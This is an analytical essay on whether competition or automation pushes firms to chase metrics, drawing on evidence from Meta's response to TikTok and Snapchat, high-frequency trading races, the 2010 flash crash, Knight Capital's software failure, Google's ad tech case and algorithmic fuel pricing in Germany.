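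The order also cites a 2023 Instagram presentation that gave Meta a commercial reason for restraint. In a survey, 56 per cent of teenagers on Instagram said it was difficult to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. This resembles the model by Calvano and colleagues, in which an app may give up some immediate revenue to keep dissatisfied users from leaving.

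These documents need caution because plaintiffs chose them. Meta told CBS News that the states' complaint relied on selective quotes and cherry-picked documents, and the judge left the disputed facts for trial. Even the basic figures are in dispute. *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered Meta to supply updated data on time spent after the states argued that Meta had skewed the times downward. A jury finding that Instagram harmed a child would also not show that TikTok had made Meta try harder to increase time spent.

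### A rival that brought its own automation

The court did not attribute the transformation of Meta's apps to TikTok alone. It named six causes:

- Smartphone ownership in America rose from 35 per cent in 2011 to 91 per cent in 2024, and people moved their conversations into texts and group chats.
- Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for watching video anywhere.
- AI became much better at finding videos that would interest a particular person.
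- Friend lists went stale as people lost touch with those they had added years before.
- TikTok put Meta under competitive pressure.
- People became less willing to post in public, which left fewer friends' posts to show.

Most of these would have pushed Meta towards recommended video even without TikTok. The company was already moving that way because of YouTube. When YouTube went down for 90 minutes in October 2018, time spent on Facebook rose by 7 per cent. An executive wrote that this confirmed the company's belief that YouTube was taking its users' time, and the episode helped persuade Meta to invest billions in video.

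TikTok is still the best explanation for the timing of Reels. The other causes built up over a decade, while Meta launched Reels about a year after identifying TikTok as a reason for Instagram's losses. The rivalry explanation also predicts that Meta would target the users it was losing fastest, and an internal TikTok document described Reels as an attempt to win back time from that group, young adults.

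Some of this testimony served Meta's interests. The antitrust ruling prevented a potential spin-off of Instagram and WhatsApp (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*), so Meta's executives had good reason to describe TikTok as a fearsome competitor. List carried out his research as Meta's expert. In the addiction cases, by contrast, Meta benefits from playing down its interest in how long people use its apps. Mosseri told the antitrust court in May 2025 that Instagram fights for hundredths of a per cent of use. Nine months later, Zuckerberg told jurors that time was only a proxy for value.

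The strongest evidence of rivalry comes from people who were not trying to help Meta win the antitrust case. The email about YouTube's failure and the estimate of Instagram's losses in 2019 predate the lawsuit. TikTok and YouTube also treated Meta as an important competitor in their internal documents. The FTC criticised how Meta interpreted its experiments but offered no substitution measurements of its own. It is therefore well established that TikTok took a lot of users' time from Meta, though the exact amount is uncertain.

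TikTok's effect as a rival is much harder to separate from the effect of its technology. TikTok succeeded largely because its software chose videos by predicted interest instead of relying on a user's friends. People spend more than 70 per cent of their time on TikTok in this feed. Meta could compete only by building something similar, so it faced a new rival and adopted better automation at the same time. If TikTok had won the same audience with human editors, Meta might have hired editors instead.

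The sequence partly fits the account by Kulveit and colleagues, in which competition forces organisations to hand more decisions to software. However, software had already ranked Meta's feeds for years, so Reels did not replace human editors. It removed a limit set by users, whose choices about whom to follow no longer restrict what the software can offer.

Instagram's earlier contest with Snapchat better isolates the effect of rivalry, because Snapchat's advantage did not come from better automated ranking. Snapchat was known for disappearing messages. In spring 2016, a survey of young people found that it had overtaken Instagram in popularity, according to the NZ Herald. Instagram copied the idea of disappearing messages later that year with Stories. In November, an employee emailed executives that the "overall company goal is total teen time spent", and that participating teams should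 put at least 50 per cent more staff on projects for teenagers.

Snapchat gained ground with teenagers, the age group that mattered most to it, and Meta responded by changing its target as well as its product. Meta already had a general goal of 12 per cent more time, so Snapchat did not create its interest in minutes. But Snapchat does seem to have made teenagers' minutes a higher priority for Meta, and it did so without competing through a more automated feed. The evidence is one episode from documents that plaintiffs selected, but it supports the rivalry explanation more directly than anything Meta did in response to TikTok.

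## What does the speed race in financial trading show?

Some trading firms compete to react first to a change in price, and a firm that falls slightly behind may get nothing, whereas Meta or TikTok would lose only some of the hours people spend on its apps. The trading firms' metric is reaction time, which they now measure in millionths of a second. Exchanges have occasionally changed how much a firm gains by being first while leaving the software in place, so trading is a good test of whether rivalry makes organisations pursue metrics harder.

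### One stale price

Futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago. Funds that hold the same companies' shares trade in and around New York. Their prices normally move together, so anyone who sees the futures price jump can tell what the funds are about to be worth.

Suppose a market maker, a firm that posts prices at which it will buy and sell, is offering 1,000 shares of such a fund at $500.00. The futures price jumps and the fund is now worth $500.05, so the offer in New York is stale. Anyone who accepts it before the market maker cancels it can sell the shares at the new price and make $50. This is latency arbitrage, which traders also call sniping. The profit comes from reacting sooner to public news, not from having private information.

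The exchange handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. If three firms try to buy within a few microseconds (millionths of a second) of one another, the first gets all 1,000 shares and the others get none. The market maker is racing too, and if its cancellation arrives first, it avoids the loss and the other firms earn nothing. A tiny improvement in speed can therefore be worth the whole $50 to whoever makes it, but it doesn't increase the $50, so the gain is entirely business stealing.

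### Why faster firms did not shrink the prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured the arbitrage opportunities that arose when the prices of Chicago stock-index futures and the largest New York fund tracking the same index diverged. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 in 2011. The median profit per unit traded hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points. Competition raised the speed a firm needed to capture an opportunity, rather than reducing the profit from it as competition usually does. Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds to 13.

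Budish and colleagues blame continuous trading, in which an exchange accepts orders at any instant and processes them one by one. Even if every firm sees the news at the same moment and has identical equipment, the exchange still has to process one order first. The table applies their reasoning to the $50 example, with one fast firm as the market maker, the rest as snipers, and each equally likely to be first.

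| Equally fast firms | Market maker's average loss per jump | Each sniper's average gain | What market making must earn per jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| 5 | $40 | $10 | $50 |
| 10 | $45 | $5 | $50 |

A firm will act as market maker only if that pays as well as sniping. It must therefore recover both its average loss and the gain it gives up by not sniping, which always add up to $50. It earns this through the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which it sells to investors and the price at which it buys from them. Investors therefore pay for the whole prize, however many firms share it. In the model, firms keep entering until their combined spending on speed equals the prize, so investors in effect pay for the cables.

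Automation mattered because it made a lead of a few microseconds valuable. Human traders on exchange floors also followed rules that favoured whoever was first, but none of them could profit from so small a lead. Because firms were rivals, each had a reason to buy such a lead, and managers decided to do so. A manager who thought the spending wasteful could have withdrawn from the race but could not have stopped it.

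### Counting the races

Ordinary market data record completed trades but not failed attempts, so researchers could not see whether anyone had lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, solved this by obtaining every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same time and at least one of them failed.

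The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Races accounted for 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

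The average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner was losing money a second later. But together the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated this to about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The global figure assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015, so it is much less certain than the count of races.

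The race costs investors only roughly 0.5 basis points, or about 50p on a £10,000 trade. Removing that cost would still make trading 17 per cent cheaper, which matters to a pension fund that trades billions. Automation has also saved investors money. Trading costs fell substantially as markets became electronic, but mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds.

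Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and accounted for 87 per cent of the losses. They were evidently still racing one another, although a truce might seem possible among so few serious competitors, and trading algorithms can learn to collude without instructions. The six also took a great deal from slower firms, which supplied 58 per cent of the stale offers.

### What happened when more fast traders arrived

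If rivalry drives the race, new competitors should make traders snipe more. Breckenfelder tested this in *How does competition among high-frequency traders affect market liquidity?* (2020), using an unusual event on the Stockholm Stock Exchange that separated growth in automated trading from growth in competition between automated traders.

In October 2009, European exchanges reduced the tick size, the smallest amount by which a price can move, for most of the leading Stockholm shares. A smaller tick makes fast trading cheaper. In one group of shares, the tick fell relative to the share price but stayed within the range that traders already knew. Fast firms traded more in these shares, but no new ones arrived, and trading the shares became no harder or more expensive. In another group, the tick fell to levels not seen before the reform, and more fast firms began to compete. Trading these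 shares became harder and more expensive. Speculative trades, in which a firm uses its speed to take other traders' offers, rose from about 29 per cent of high-frequency trading to 41 per cent.

This is some of the best evidence for the rivalry explanation. Software did more of the trading in both groups, but conditions worsened only where it faced new competitors. However, the tick had also fallen by different amounts in the two groups, and an exceptionally small tick may have effects of its own. The study covers only an index of 30 shares for about eight months.

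A Canadian study, *High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard and Garriott, 2019), found the opposite. It followed 279 shares on Alpha, an exchange that opened in November 2008 with no high-frequency traders. Eleven arrived over the next four years. Alpha's bid-ask spreads were at first wider than those on the larger Toronto exchange, and narrowed to match them only after about four fast firms were trading a given share. Newcomers that mainly posted offers made trading cheaper for everyone else, and those that mainly took other people's offers did no identifiable harm. An earlier version of the paper adds that new entrants seem to have made fast trading less profitable.

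The two results may differ because the firms were competing to do different things. Alpha was a new exchange with wide spreads, so a fast firm could win business by offering investors a better price. In Stockholm, the newcomers apparently found more profit in sniping. Brogaard and Garriott also could not follow the firms to other exchanges, so they would have missed any harm the firms did in Toronto.

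Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, provide broader evidence for this distinction. They trained a model on 2009 data that identified fast traders, then used it to estimate fast trading in 8,314 American shares from 2010 to 2023. An increase of one standard deviation in fast trading that supplied offers was associated with spreads 28 per cent lower, while the same increase in fast trading that took offers was associated with spreads 38 per cent higher. They warn against reading these figures as exact causal effects. If the directions are right, the harm from rivalry depends on whether the market rewards firms for using speed to keep their own prices up to date, which serves investors, or to trade against others' outdated prices, which does not.

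### Removing the reward for being first

Budish and colleagues proposed changing the trading rules without changing the software. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and fills them together at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its stale offer. If it didn't, the snipers would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards $500.05 and give most of the $50 to the market maker.

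Speed would still matter occasionally. A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals gains an advantage only when news arrives so late in the interval between auctions that the firm can respond in time and its rivals can't. With an interval of a tenth of a second, that happens about one time in a thousand. The interval can't be too long either, because prices go out of date while people wait. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the total cost as U-shaped, because sniping raises it at short intervals and stale prices raise it at long ones.

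The best test ran in reverse, when the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading in March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest shares with shares in South Korea. After the switch, market makers in Taiwan lost more to better-informed or faster traders, and trading costs rose. The losses grew most in heavily traded shares, where latency arbitrage tends to be most common. In the least traded shares, savings elsewhere offset the losses, so overall costs did not change.

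Taiwan had electronic trading both before and after the switch to continuous trading, so the result suggests that the reward for being first matters in its own right. But Indriawan and colleagues did not observe races directly, and continuous trading may have attracted firms with faster software. The switch also came at the start of the pandemic. The researchers chose South Korea for comparison partly because its response to the virus resembled Taiwan's, and they got similar results for periods further from the first outbreak.

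Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong as the comparison and concluded that the switch had lowered bid-ask spreads and made prices more stable. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with an obvious interest in the rules, which is a reason for caution, but its comparison could still be right. Each study shows that trading volume rose. Indriawan and colleagues suggest that sniping probably produced some of the increase, since each successful snipe is a trade.

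Few exchanges have adopted auctions, partly because exchanges earn fees on each trade and so benefit from higher volume. They also sell fast connections and data, and *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites this income as the reason established exchanges have kept continuous trading. If only one exchange switched to auctions, it would probably lose business to the others. Exchanges therefore face some of the same pressure as traders, and a reform that would benefit investors may never be in any one exchange's interest.

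Several European exchanges run auctions alongside continuous trading. According to *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU regulator, reported in April 2026 that publicly displayed continuous trading had declined between 2022 and 2025, while frequent batch auctions and some other methods had grown. The auctions were concentrated on a few venues. Some investors evidently prefer the auctions, but these figures don't show whether racing has declined, because firms can still race in the continuous markets.

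Speed bumps, which briefly delay orders, are a weaker remedy. IEX, an American exchange, delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. This slows the market maker's cancellation as much as the sniper's order, so it doesn't change which arrives first. The delay mainly protects certain orders that the exchange itself reprices without waiting.

NYSE Amex, a smaller American exchange, introduced a similar round-trip delay of 700 microseconds in July 2017. Ibikunle and colleagues estimate that, compared with shares listed on other exchanges, fast trading that took offers fell by 2.8 per cent and fast trading that supplied them fell by 4.6 per cent. Firms that moved to another exchange still count in these estimates, so the fall on Amex itself may have been larger. Fast trading therefore fell when speed was rewarded less, as the rivalry explanation predicts, but the delay deterred market makers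 more than snipers. Ibikunle and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam, who found that spreads widened after the delay began.

### A selling program that ignored the price

The most famous failure of automated trading, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, had much less to do with rivalry. That afternoon, S&P 500 futures fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes and then recovered. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated the crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September.

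Investigators found that a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program's target for the next minute would be about 900. If nervous traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, the target would rise to 3,600, even if no new buyer had appeared.

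High-frequency traders first bought contracts from the program, then began reselling them. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

The same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time. In May 2010, all 75,000 took about 20 minutes. This is unusually direct support for the lost-moderation view, because the seller and the task were much the same but the later program ignored price. The comparison isn't exact, because traders were more anxious in May 2010. It was also a person who chose that program, when the company already had others that considered price.

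The regulators did not blame competition for the design of the program, and the fund company was not racing anyone. Rivalry among the fast traders may still have made the market more fragile. Budish and colleagues predicted in a letter to the futures regulator that batch auctions would make small flash crashes less likely by encouraging market makers to offer more shares at each price, but this was not a finding about 2010.

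Others have disputed how much the program mattered. CME, the exchange that ran the futures market, pointed out that more than half of the program's sales took place while prices were recovering. In 2016, Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel. American prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash.

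Software also helped to end the fall. An automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Many firms' trading systems had meanwhile paused automatically so that staff could decide whether to continue, and some chose to withdraw. With so few offers left, some shares briefly traded for a penny. Their caution was reasonable for each firm, but it made this part of the crash worse.

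### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest American market makers, lost more than $460 million through a software error. The SEC explained the cause in an order against the firm in October 2013. Knight had written new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which opened that morning. A technician copied the code to only seven of Knight's eight servers.

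The new code reused a setting that had switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched that function on again. It was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted them, so the function kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made about 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares in 45 minutes.

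Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well. The SEC fined Knight $12 million and criticised its controls. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check that the code was on every server, and no automatic limit to stop trading when losses threatened the firm.

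The order does not mention competition as a cause. Knight may have hurried, since the SEC had approved the exchange's programme less than a month before it opened and Knight could have lost business by missing the first day, but that is speculation. The loss shows how much damage automation can do before anyone intervenes. A trader placing those orders by hand would have had time to question them. The loss wasn't a case of metric pursuit, because nobody at Knight wanted more trades for their own sake. Because Knight bore the loss itself, its competitors had a selfish reason to improve their own controls. A platform has less of a selfish reason to do so when the harm falls on its users.

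## What do advertising networks show?

The software that sells advertising space on websites serves companies with different aims, unlike trading firms, which race one another for the same offer. Advertisers want customers, publishers (the owners of the sites) want to sell space, and the company that runs the auction wants a share of the price. Advertisers compete fiercely with one another, and so do publishers. Google operates between the two groups, and an American court ruled in April 2025 that it had unlawfully monopolised parts of the business. Advertising can therefore show how hard a firm with market power pursues its metric.

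### From page load to winning bid

Suppose someone opens a recipe page with space for one advertisement. The publisher's ad server, the software that manages the sale and display of its space, requests offers from one or more ad exchanges. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* explains that an exchange collects and ranks bids from many buying tools almost instantly. Each tool uses data about the page and the reader to predict how likely she is to buy something, then bids accordingly on behalf of advertisers. The ad server compares the exchange's best bid with any other offers and displays the winning advertisement while the page loads.

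In this made-up example, a conversion is whatever the advertiser wants the reader to do, such as buying shoes or opening an account. An impression is one display of an advertisement.

| Advertiser | Profit per conversion | Conversions expected per 1,000 impressions | Value of 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | $20 | 0.2 | $4 |
| Bank | $150 | 0.02 | $3 |
| Game maker | $2 | 1 | $2 |

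If each advertiser bids the full value and the winner pays its bid, the shoe shop wins at $4 per thousand. According to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*, publishers pay a 20 per cent fee on Google's exchange, AdX, so Google would keep 80 cents and the publisher $3.20. But if the bank's software detects that this reader is three times as likely as average to open an account, the bank can bid $9 and win.

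Advertisers use conversions to estimate the sales that advertising causes, but the measure is imperfect because some people who see a shoe advertisement would have bought the shoes anyway. Many advertisers rely on a cruder metric, the price of a thousand impressions. Publishers try to raise impressions, or clicks if advertisers pay by the click, although in the long run they also need readers to come back. The exchange's metric is revenue, which grows with the amount advertisers spend through it, whether or not the advertising works.

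### Few rivals in the middle

Advertisers bid against one another for each impression, and a publisher can lose advertisers' money to thousands of other sites. Companies that supply ad-buying tools also face strong rivals. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* links a fall in revenue at The Trade Desk, a large independent supplier, partly to growing competition from Amazon.

Google's position in the middle of the chain was much more secure. Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025) explains that the court found Google liable for monopolising ad exchanges and publishers' ad servers for display advertising on the open web. The court also found that Google had unlawfully tied the two products by requiring publishers who wanted access to its exchange, AdX, to use its ad server. It rejected a separate claim about networks that serve advertisers.

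Google's auction rules helped it keep this position. First Look let AdX buy space before other exchanges could compete for it. Last Look let AdX see the highest rival bid before making its own, so it could beat an offer of $3.00 with $3.01 even if its advertiser would have paid $4. Under the Unified Pricing Rules, publishers could not set a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that such policies strengthened the monopoly and led publishers to pay too much.

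An expert for the government's side estimated that ending the Unified Pricing Rules alone would cut AdX's fee from 20 per cent to about 16.6 per cent, close to what rivals charge, according to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. Publishers would then receive $83.40 of every $100 spent through AdX instead of $80.

Google therefore used its market power to raise revenue at its customers' expense, even though it could have afforded not to. This counts against the idea that only firms facing strong competition pursue a metric hard. The business model is a simpler explanation, because a company that takes a percentage of every sale earns more when customers spend more, however few rivals it has.

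However, Google's rules also kept competitors out, and a monopolist may pursue revenue hard because it fears losing its monopoly. The case also provides little evidence about whether automation made Google care more about revenue. Software ran these auctions from the beginning, applying rules that managers chose, so there is no earlier period of selling impressions by hand to compare them with.

The remedy could eventually provide a better test by increasing competition while leaving the software in place. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema decided that Google must stop tying its products, give up the three auction rules for most sales and let AdX bid through rival ad servers and Prebid, an open-source system for collecting bids. She refused to make Google sell AdX. A monitor will check compliance for six years. Google had also agreed that AdWords, its buying tool, would not bid in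 discriminatory ways that harmed advertisers and publishers (Department of Justice, 2026).

None of these changes is in force yet. They take effect 60 days after the judge enters a final judgment. Google wants twice as long as the government would allow to open its ad exchange to rivals (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). In mid-November 2026, according to Digiday, the two sides were still working through the judgment, and Google intended to appeal against the finding that it had broken the law. The European Commission takes a stricter view of the same conduct and considers the sale of part of Google's services the only adequate remedy (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

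### Sites built to carry advertising

Competition among publishers may create some of the pressure that Google lacked. Anyone can set up a website and sell advertising space on it, and some people set up sites only to do that. AdExchanger's *Advertisers, Here’s One Weird Trick From The ANA That Could Save You* describes these "made-for-advertising" sites as full of clickbait, filler and slideshows, sometimes with more advertising slots than words.

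Suppose one of these sites pays 3 cents to attract a visitor through a cheap advertisement elsewhere. It then shows her 30 advertisements at $2 per thousand, which brings in 6 cents, or 4.8 cents after a 20 per cent fee. A site that showed her eight advertisements at $4 per thousand would keep only about 2.6 cents, less than the cost of attracting her. Among sites that buy their audience, competition therefore selects for crowded pages, much as Alchian described. A newspaper whose readers come without paid promotion is freer to show fewer advertisements.

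The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, examined $123 million of advertising spending by 21 of its members between September 2022 and January 2023. The money bought 35.5 billion impressions. Made-for-advertising sites received 21 per cent of the impressions and 15 per cent of the money (ANA, 2023). These shares imply that an impression there cost about a third less than one elsewhere.

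The ANA concluded that advertisers cared mainly about getting the most impressions for each dollar, sometimes to their own detriment. According to the law firm Reed Smith, however, the advertisers themselves gave their highest ratings to measures of quality, such as whether an advertisement was viewable and whether a human was there to see it. Yet half of the impressions they bought cost less than $3 per thousand.

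Automation also removed a check on where the money went. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far more than anyone could inspect. A person choosing publications by name would probably have rejected a slideshow full of advertisements, but the buying software's instruction to find cheap impressions did not exclude it. This fits the lost-moderation view, although people had also given the software a poor target.

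### When buyers started choosing sites again

The ANA advised its members to exclude made-for-advertising sites unless they specifically wanted them. In a follow-up report, it recommended that companies using more than 40,000 sites choose 75 to 100 trusted sellers instead. Buyers also moved towards private marketplaces, where a seller offers its space only to selected advertisers. According to another Reed Smith summary, 59 per cent of spending in the original study went through open marketplaces. By the third quarter of 2025, private marketplaces accounted for 81.6 per cent of spending, and ANA (2025) found that made-for-advertising sites received only 0.39 per cent.

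The figures before and after the fall from 15 per cent are not directly comparable. The later ones come from a different group of companies, which had joined a programme to monitor their purchases, and include advertising on internet-connected televisions, whereas the original study mostly covered websites and apps. Television made up 45.6 per cent of spending in the later quarter. Even if none of that money could have gone to made-for-advertising sites, their share of the remaining spending would be only about 0.7 per cent, roughly a twentieth of what it was in the original study. The change in companies is harder to correct for.

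The share rose again to 1.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. ANA (2026) identified "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated content) as an emerging type of made-for-advertising material. AI-generated text and pictures make it easier to open new sites faster than buyers can exclude them. However, the number of companies taking part also grew from 54 to 86 that quarter, so some of the increase may have come from new participants that had not yet excluded such sites from their campaigns.

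Chasing the lowest price seems to have cost advertisers money. In the second quarter of 2026, the companies that got the least from their spending paid $6.55 per thousand impressions, while the better performers paid $7.90. But when ANA (2026) counted only impressions that were measurable, viewable, free of fraud and not on made-for-advertising sites, the first group had paid $13.80 per thousand and the second $11.94. ANA (2026) also reports case studies in which advertisers who targeted quality-adjusted measures cut their cost per conversion by nearly 40 per cent, though successful companies are more likely to feature in case studies.

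Advertisers could be choosier without falling behind their competitors, because the benefit of avoiding bad sites went to the advertiser that avoided them. A platform that gives up user time to protect its users may not make up the loss. The auctions remained automated and publishers still competed for the money, but people limited where the software could bid, which changed what publishers had to offer to win their business. This is some of the best evidence that people can restrain automated systems while competing with each other, at least when the restraint benefits them.

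### Fewer advertisements, more minutes

Meta also runs automated auctions, but it owns the feeds where the advertisements appear. If bad advertisements drive people away, Meta loses their time and the chance to show them more advertisements. Its auction therefore charges less for advertisements that are more engaging and relevant to the user.

Meta has to balance time spent against ad load, the share of posts that are advertisements. In the FTC's case against Meta, the US District Court for the District of Columbia described an experiment in which Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent 7 per cent more time there. Zuckerberg had told Meta's board that ad load was a "tax". Software sets ad load separately for each person and shows more advertisements to people whose use is predicted to fall least in response.

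Advertisements reduce the time people spend on Facebook only slightly. If the effect is proportional, halving the number of advertisements per post would raise time on Facebook by about 3.5 per cent, but Meta would show only about 52 per cent as many advertisements (0.5 × 1.035). Meta estimated that even teenagers, who are more sensitive to advertisements than most users, would use Facebook only 3 per cent more often if it cut their ad load by 80 per cent. In the short run, the extra time can't make up for the lost revenue unless the price of each advertisement rises a great deal.

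Yet Meta gives up revenue in the short term by showing fewer advertisements on Reels. The FTC argued that Meta could show more advertisements among friends' posts because it had a monopoly there, but had to show fewer alongside short videos because people could watch those on other apps. The court rejected the monopoly claim, but a weaker version of the argument could still be right, since a firm can face more competition in one part of its business than another even if it has no monopoly.

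Another possible explanation is that Meta launched Reels as it had launched Stories, with few advertisements at first. If ad load on Reels catches up with the rest of Instagram while TikTok remains a strong competitor, the low starting level was probably an investment in a new product. A lasting gap would support the FTC's explanation, though it could also mean that short videos suit fewer advertisements.

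The history of Meta's other feeds is inconclusive. Meta steadily increased their ad load, which the FTC treated as a sign of market power. The court was not persuaded, because Meta generally waited until its ads had become more relevant before adding more. The ads may therefore not have become a greater burden on users, even though there were more of them.

If the FTC was right about Reels, competition led Meta to lower ad load in order to raise time spent. People who use a free app see advertisements instead of paying, so they benefit when competition reduces ad load. But at half the ad load, a platform needs twice as many minutes of viewing to show the same number of advertisements, which gives it a strong reason to keep people watching. Researchers would conclude that competition had made Meta less aggressive if they measured only ad load, but could conclude the opposite if they measured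 only time spent.

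## What happens when rivalry and automation vary separately?

German petrol stations come closer to an experiment than Meta or Google, whose records don't show the separate effects of rivalry and automation. Only some stations have a local competitor, and from 2017 only some let software set their prices.

### Petrol stations that let software set the price

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) measured how pricing software affected fuel stations' margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price. Stations don't announce that they have bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from the price changes that every German station must report to a public database.

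Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a summary. For each station, the researchers found the week of the sharpest change in each of four measures of its pricing: the number of price changes a day, the speed of its response to competitors, its sensitivity to oil prices, and its sensitivity to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were starting to sell such software widely.

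Stations that adopted the software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins. A capable manager might both buy the software and run a more profitable station. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to any one station. By this estimate, the software raised margins by about 15 per cent on average.

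Markets differed widely around the average. An earlier draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), grouped them by the number of stations in a postcode.

| Stations in the postcode | Who sets prices | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | Software | No significant change |
| Two | Software at one, people at the other | No change |
| Two | Software at both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

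(The changes for two stations are relative to postcodes where people set both prices.)

The draft used three measures and counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters. The published version therefore reclassified many stations, but the pattern held. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent.

If human price-setters had been charging drivers less than they could, software should have raised margins even at stations with no local competitor. Margins at those stations did not rise, and their highest prices fell. This counts against the lost-moderation view, although an owner with no competitor may already have charged as much as drivers would pay, leaving little moderation to remove. Postcodes are also a rough guide to competition, because a station alone in its postcode may have a rival just across the boundary.

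But the result doesn't fit a simple rivalry explanation either. Competing petrol stations win customers by cutting prices, so rivalry holds down their margins and benefits drivers. Competition between platforms for users' time doesn't always benefit the users. At the petrol stations, software raised the profit metric by weakening competition, so it had this effect only where stations had competitors.

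### Why fast responses can keep prices high

Some made-up figures show how this could happen. Two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 12 cents, so each earns €60 an hour, or €600 over a ten-hour day. One cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 700 litres an hour, which earns it €70 an hour until the other station matches the cut. Each then sells 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents and earns €50 an hour for the rest of the day.

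If the competitor takes six hours to respond, the station that cut its price earns €620, more than if it had left the price alone. If the competitor responds within an hour, the station earns €520 at most and would have earned more without the cut. Software that matches every cut immediately therefore removes the reason to cut, even if the owners care no more about profit than before and have not agreed on anything. Where only one station has the software, it can still gain by undercutting a slow human competitor, which may be why margins did not rise there.

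The German stations behaved much like this. Once both stations in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to answer a price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. However, margins did not start to rise until about a year after both had adopted, and fast responses alone would have raised them sooner. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the software gradually learned that undercutting was unprofitable.

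Another possibility is that competing stations bought the same product, whose supplier could then use data from both. The researchers could not see which software a station used, and they stress that they have no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any supplier or brand. Brown and MacKay's theoretical paper *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows that prices can also rise without collusion, because a firm whose software reacts quickly is in effect committed to its response. In their model, one firm with better technology can be enough to raise everyone's prices, but this did not happen at the German stations.

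### Programs that learn not to compete

Simulations can show whether pricing software learns this kind of restraint without being instructed to. In "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simple programs sell competing products to simulated customers. The programs used a method called Q-learning, in which each one estimated the profit it could expect from each price, given what every program had charged in the previous round. Each program usually chose the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tried another at random, and updated its estimates from the results.

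After a great many rounds, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level, though they could not communicate and had not been told to collude. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the higher price. With three or four sellers, the extra profit was smaller but did not disappear.

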